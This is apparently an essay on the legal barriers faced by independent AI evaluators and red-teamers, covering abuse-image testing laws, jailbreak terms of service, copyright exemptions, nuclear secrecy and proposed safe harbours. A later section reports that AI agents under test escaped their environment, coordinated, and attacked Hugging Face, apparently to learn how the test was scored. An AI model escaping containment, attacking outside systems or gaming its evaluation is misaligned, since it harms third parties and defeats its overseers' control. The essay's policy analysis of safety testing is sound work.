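The legal risk is greatest in testing whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse material. The direct test is to request it, which creates an illegal image if the safeguards fail and shows only that one request failed if they hold. The UK Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) described companies as "legally blocked" from such tests or at significant legal risk, and unable to tell when their safeguards failed. Mithani (2025) reports in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that the United States has no federal protection for companies or researchers who run these tests. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its possession law, but the stricter federal law still applies there.

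People who build or share models have a related problem. In Germany, Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026), one of whom works at a Bavarian cybercrime prosecution office, warn in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* that researchers and developers who provide a model may be at legal risk over what users generate with it. Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, possess or supply a program or service made or adapted for creating abuse images. The offence was not yet in force in August. It has defences for preventing or investigating crime, for the intelligence agencies and for the communications regulator Ofcom, but no separate one for research. Someone who altered a public model to show how easily its safeguards can be removed would have to argue that this helped to prevent crime.

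Testing a chatbot is more often a breach of contract than a crime. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of most leading AI companies prohibited jailbreaking, which means wording requests so that a model ignores its safety rules. A company could also try to sue under the CFAA or, if the tester got round a technical lock, section 1201. When the New York Times sued OpenAI, the company tried to have the case dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model was hacking.

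Nuclear weapons raise a different difficulty because the US Atomic Energy Act treats information about weapon design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private person working from public sources. In 1979 the government got a court order to stop the magazine The Progressive from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together without secret documents. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material. An evaluator who asks a model how such a bomb works can't check the answer without classified information, and if the answer is right, passing it on may be a crime. Anthropic has worked on these tests since 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear warheads.

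| What the evaluator tests | What she may break | Who can permit it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a generator makes child abuse images | Criminal law | In Britain, ministers; in the United States, no general route |
| Whether a hosted chatbot gives forbidden answers | Contract, possibly the CFAA | The company |
| What a technical lock hides | Section 1201 | The copyright owner, or officials through an exemption |
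| Whether a model knows how to build a nuclear weapon | Atomic Energy Act | The US Energy Department |

### What evaluators say they avoid

Longpre and 22 co-authors based their account on informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues. They described researchers who waited to see what happened to the first person who tried a kind of test, then stayed within the same limits. Some chose milder attacks, or tested text instead of images. Others shared their findings with only a few close contacts because they did not know what they could safely publish.

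OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts over public-interest research, Midjourney most often. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, one of the co-authors, without explanation after he and Gary Marcus showed that its image generator had a plagiarism problem. Replacing accounts cost hundreds of dollars and was difficult because the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses. Its terms warned users whose infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You".

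Most testing went to two companies' models. Researchers liked Meta's Llama because they could download it and test it on their own machines without the risk of losing an account. They liked OpenAI's models because many people used them and the company often did not enforce its rules. Testing Llama in place of a competitor's hosted model is substitution, and the results may not carry over. A jailbreak that works on Llama may fail on the hosted model, which may have extra filters that outsiders never see.

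Longpre and colleagues admit that their sample is skewed because it leaves out people who decided against safety research or were put off by legal uncertainty, so it probably misses most of the abandonment. But they were also asking companies for protection, and they give no figures. They also list more than a dozen published attacks on AI models, so the companies' terms clearly did not stop jailbreak research in general. If the terms ended any work, it was probably the riskier kind.

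The best evidence of abandonment concerns child sexual abuse images. Thorn, an American charity that builds technology to fight such abuse, has a strong reason to run these tests. David Rust-Smith, an engineer there, told Mithani that Thorn would do more of them itself, "but we don't", because nobody knows which parts are legally risky. When one of Thorn's models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who can legally store and review the material. Mithani found that few companies discuss such tests publicly, so outsiders don't know how many are being done.

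Some developers use indirect tests instead. Thorn suggests assuming that a model that can depict both children and adult nudity can combine the two, so a developer might remove one of these subjects from the training data. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, and colleagues tested this kind of filtering with harmless content. They filtered out about 94% of the training data for a concept such as children, and the model could still produce a child wearing glasses. An evaluator who only checks that a developer filtered its data could therefore approve an unsafe model.

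### Promises not to sue or suspend

Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for two promises. A legal safe harbour would commit a company not to sue people who test in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour would commit the company not to suspend those people's accounts, or at least to give them an independent review and an appeal.

For most evaluators, the technical promise not to close their accounts probably matters more than a promise not to sue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctoral student has a 20% chance of losing her account. That would waste $300 of credit and delay her thesis by two months, and the delay would cost $6,000. She also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a lawsuit costing $50,000. Her expected cost is $60 for the credit, $1,200 for the delay and $50 for the lawsuit, or $1,310 in total. A promise not to sue would remove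 only $50 of that.

Some companies offer researchers partial protection. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues thought its scope was still unclear. Meta and Anthropic promised protection for traditional security research but kept "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that none of seven top developers offered comprehensive protection. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre and others in 2025, proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, reporting programmes that cover more than security, and a way to warn every company whose models share a flaw. In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard promise for AI testing that companies can adopt.

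A company that makes these promises can give up its own right to sue, but it can't give a tester permission to commit a crime, however it words the promise. Longpre and colleagues therefore recommend that governments provide their own safe harbours for testing whether models produce illegal content.

In 2024, AI researchers sought but failed to win a section 1201 exemption for research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, including whether their output was sexually explicit or infringed copyright. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these requests, supported an exemption modelled on the one for security research. Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, recommended against it. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, she agreed that the subject was important but said the harm came from companies'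 control of their platforms, not from section 1201. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office made the same point in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), saying the request was "not within the scope of 1201".

Perlmutter was probably right about the cause, since an exemption would not have reopened any suspended accounts. But evaluators who had hoped copyright officials would protect them could only rely on the companies' promises or turn to Congress. The next decision is due in October 2027, and researchers who want a different result will have to show that section 1201 itself has stopped a test.

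### Britain's authorised testers

The British government has chosen to license testers. Sections 111 and 112 of the Crime and Policing Act, in force since 29 June 2026, let ministers make regulations giving authorised people a defence when they test whether a technology can produce prohibited material. The defence can cover offences involving abuse images, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. An earlier version of the clause covered only the investigation of abuse-image generators, until the government widened it in November 2025.

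The power protects nobody until ministers write the regulations and both houses of Parliament approve them, and the government must then authorise each tester. The regulations may set conditions and fees, and make breaking a condition a crime punishable by a fine. An authorised tester could then be prosecuted for careless testing under a rule that would not apply to anyone else.

How many people will qualify depends on the government. Ministers can authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes abuse images, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The foundation, which welcomed the change (IWF, 2025), had complained that testers could commit an offence by inadvertently creating an image. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, expects "a small number of organisations"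 to be authorised (*Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*). The institute is helping to design conditions to keep images from leaking and protect testers' wellbeing.

The act does not stop ministers from authorising a university. But a student who finds a dangerous flaw on her own would still be outside the scheme, like the academics and hobbyists left out of the planned British defence for security researchers. The case for a short list of authorised testers is stronger here than in security research, because each extra tester is another person who may lawfully create abuse images, and an abuser could pose as a researcher.

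American reformers face the same trade-off. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour. She has also suggested a public letter from the Justice Department, which the department could withdraw as easily as its 2022 policy on security research. To keep abusers out, she suggested limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors. That would let the big developers test their own models but would not help independent evaluators. She told Mithani that some people in Congress see even this as a favour to big technology companies. In January 2026, after the Grok chatbot had produced sexualised images of real people, she wrote in the New York Times that the law still did not separate well-meaning testers from malicious users (quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*).

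### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked. If any event were going to prompt a law against testing dangerous models, this was a likely one.

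No prominent proposal since then would restrict evaluation, and some would add to it. Within weeks the White House finalised a voluntary scheme for testing the hacking ability of advanced models (Stanciuc (2026), *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI confirmed what had happened. The bill would require developers to be able to shut a model down immediately (Nextgov/FCW (2026), *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*). Companies would also have to report certain incidents and keep the records investigators need (Ted Lieu's office, *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*).

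The bill most likely to affect evaluators is the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, reported that nobody had faced criminal charges over the break-in by mid-October, because the CFAA requires human intent. The bill would amend the CFAA to close that gap. According to the fullest account, a Taiwanese report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, people who operate an agent would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew it would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack.

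A developer usually learns that its agent can hack by testing it, so prosecutors could use an evaluator's report as evidence. If the bill had covered only what developers knew, they would have had a reason to avoid testing. The words "should have known" weaken that incentive, since a company that skipped an ordinary test might still be liable. An outside laboratory that runs somebody else's agent faces a greater risk, because a court might treat it as the operator if the agent escaped. OpenAI could not contain its agents, and a university group with three staff would be less likely to succeed. A cautious university would probably stop testing for hacking ability and leave that to the developers.

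California's lawsuit creates a similar pressure. On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging public nuisance and unfair competition. He said it had "knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight or safety procedures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). He is seeking civil penalties and changes to how the company works, but not an end to testing. The complaint is about how OpenAI tested and what it told the public.

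*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. It had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents, according to Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026). A company that never tested its agents would have had no such number to report. OpenAI says the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found. If it loses, other companies may decide to run fewer risky tests or count incidents more narrowly. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding information, so a company that disclosed everything might be in a better position. The case has only just begun, and companies could draw either lesson from it.

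Bans on capability research could restrict evaluation by accident. An emergency order under the July text of the FRONTIER Act could restrict a model's "internal use", which seems to include testing it unless the order makes an exception. On Reason's reading of the Sanders-Casar bill, an evaluator could not lawfully keep a copy of a forbidden model. An exemption for safety testing would easily fix both problems, but legislators can leave such an exemption out even when specialists ask for it, as they did with Germany's hacking-tool offence.

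### Evaluators compared with security researchers

| | Independent security researcher | Independent AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Typical cost | One device, which she then owns | Account fees for hosted models, or rented chips for downloaded ones |
| What the company can do without a court | Send a threatening letter | Close her account |
| American legal protection | A section 1201 exemption and the 2022 Justice Department policy | The same for security flaws, but doubtful for bias or other harmful output |
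| Legal support | Specialist lawyers with decades of cases | Often the same lawyers, with hardly any cases about AI |
| What she would gain abroad | Sometimes a more lenient computer-crime law | The same company terms, and similar laws on abuse images |

A security researcher who ignores a lawyer's letter can still study a product she owns, but an evaluator of a hosted model can't continue after the company closes her account unless she hides who she is. Asking for permission first may not help much. Most companies in the permission experiment ignored independent researchers, and Longpre and colleagues describe AI companies' access programmes as favouring people with connections.

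Evaluators can test many things on downloadable models without anyone's consent, as security researchers do with a phone they have bought. AI companies also want outside testers for some purposes, since published jailbreaks help them find what to fix. If enforcement against jailbreakers stays as lax as it was at OpenAI in 2024, most of this research will continue openly.

An evaluator would gain little by moving abroad. A chatbot's terms apply to customers in Toronto as well as in Boston, and the company can suspend accounts in either city. Abuse images are illegal in nearly every country she might move to, and classified information would be harder to get abroad. Cavallo could collect Argentine prices from abroad because they were on public websites, but an AI company decides who may log in to its model.

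If governments tighten the limits on AI evaluation, more of the restricted tests should therefore end, or pass to company staff, contractors and a few authorised bodies, than move abroad. This has largely happened with abuse images. Thorn holds back from testing, Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts run tests, and the British scheme will add a short list of organisations. With chatbots, I expect more substitution, as independent researchers test downloadable models and avoid the riskiest subjects on hosted ones. Some will also use false names or share results privately. Tests by authorised insiders will still make models safer, but outsiders may be unable to check them, and a company's own staff have less reason to publish an embarrassing result.

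Britain could prove this prediction wrong. Once it authorises testers, an American developer with a London office could test there whether its models produce abuse images, provided it kept the images out of the United States. RSA did something comparable when it had its encryption written in Brisbane. If several American companies move this work to Britain while Congress does nothing, relocation will have mattered much more than the comparison above suggests.

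Researchers could use papers to test the prediction for the rest of the field. They could count evaluations of the restricted kind, such as tests of hacking ability, before and after a new law, and compare them with evaluations that no law restricts, such as tests of mathematical skill. They would record each author's country and whether the author worked for a developer. The prediction fails if restricted tests by independent authors at home fall and at least half of the loss reappears under independent authors abroad within three years, beyond any shift in the comparison group. It also fails if these tests don't fall at home. If the big developers adopt a safe harbour with strong legal and technical promises and independent testing doesn't grow, then legal fear was not the main obstacle, and evaluators lacked money, computing power or interest.
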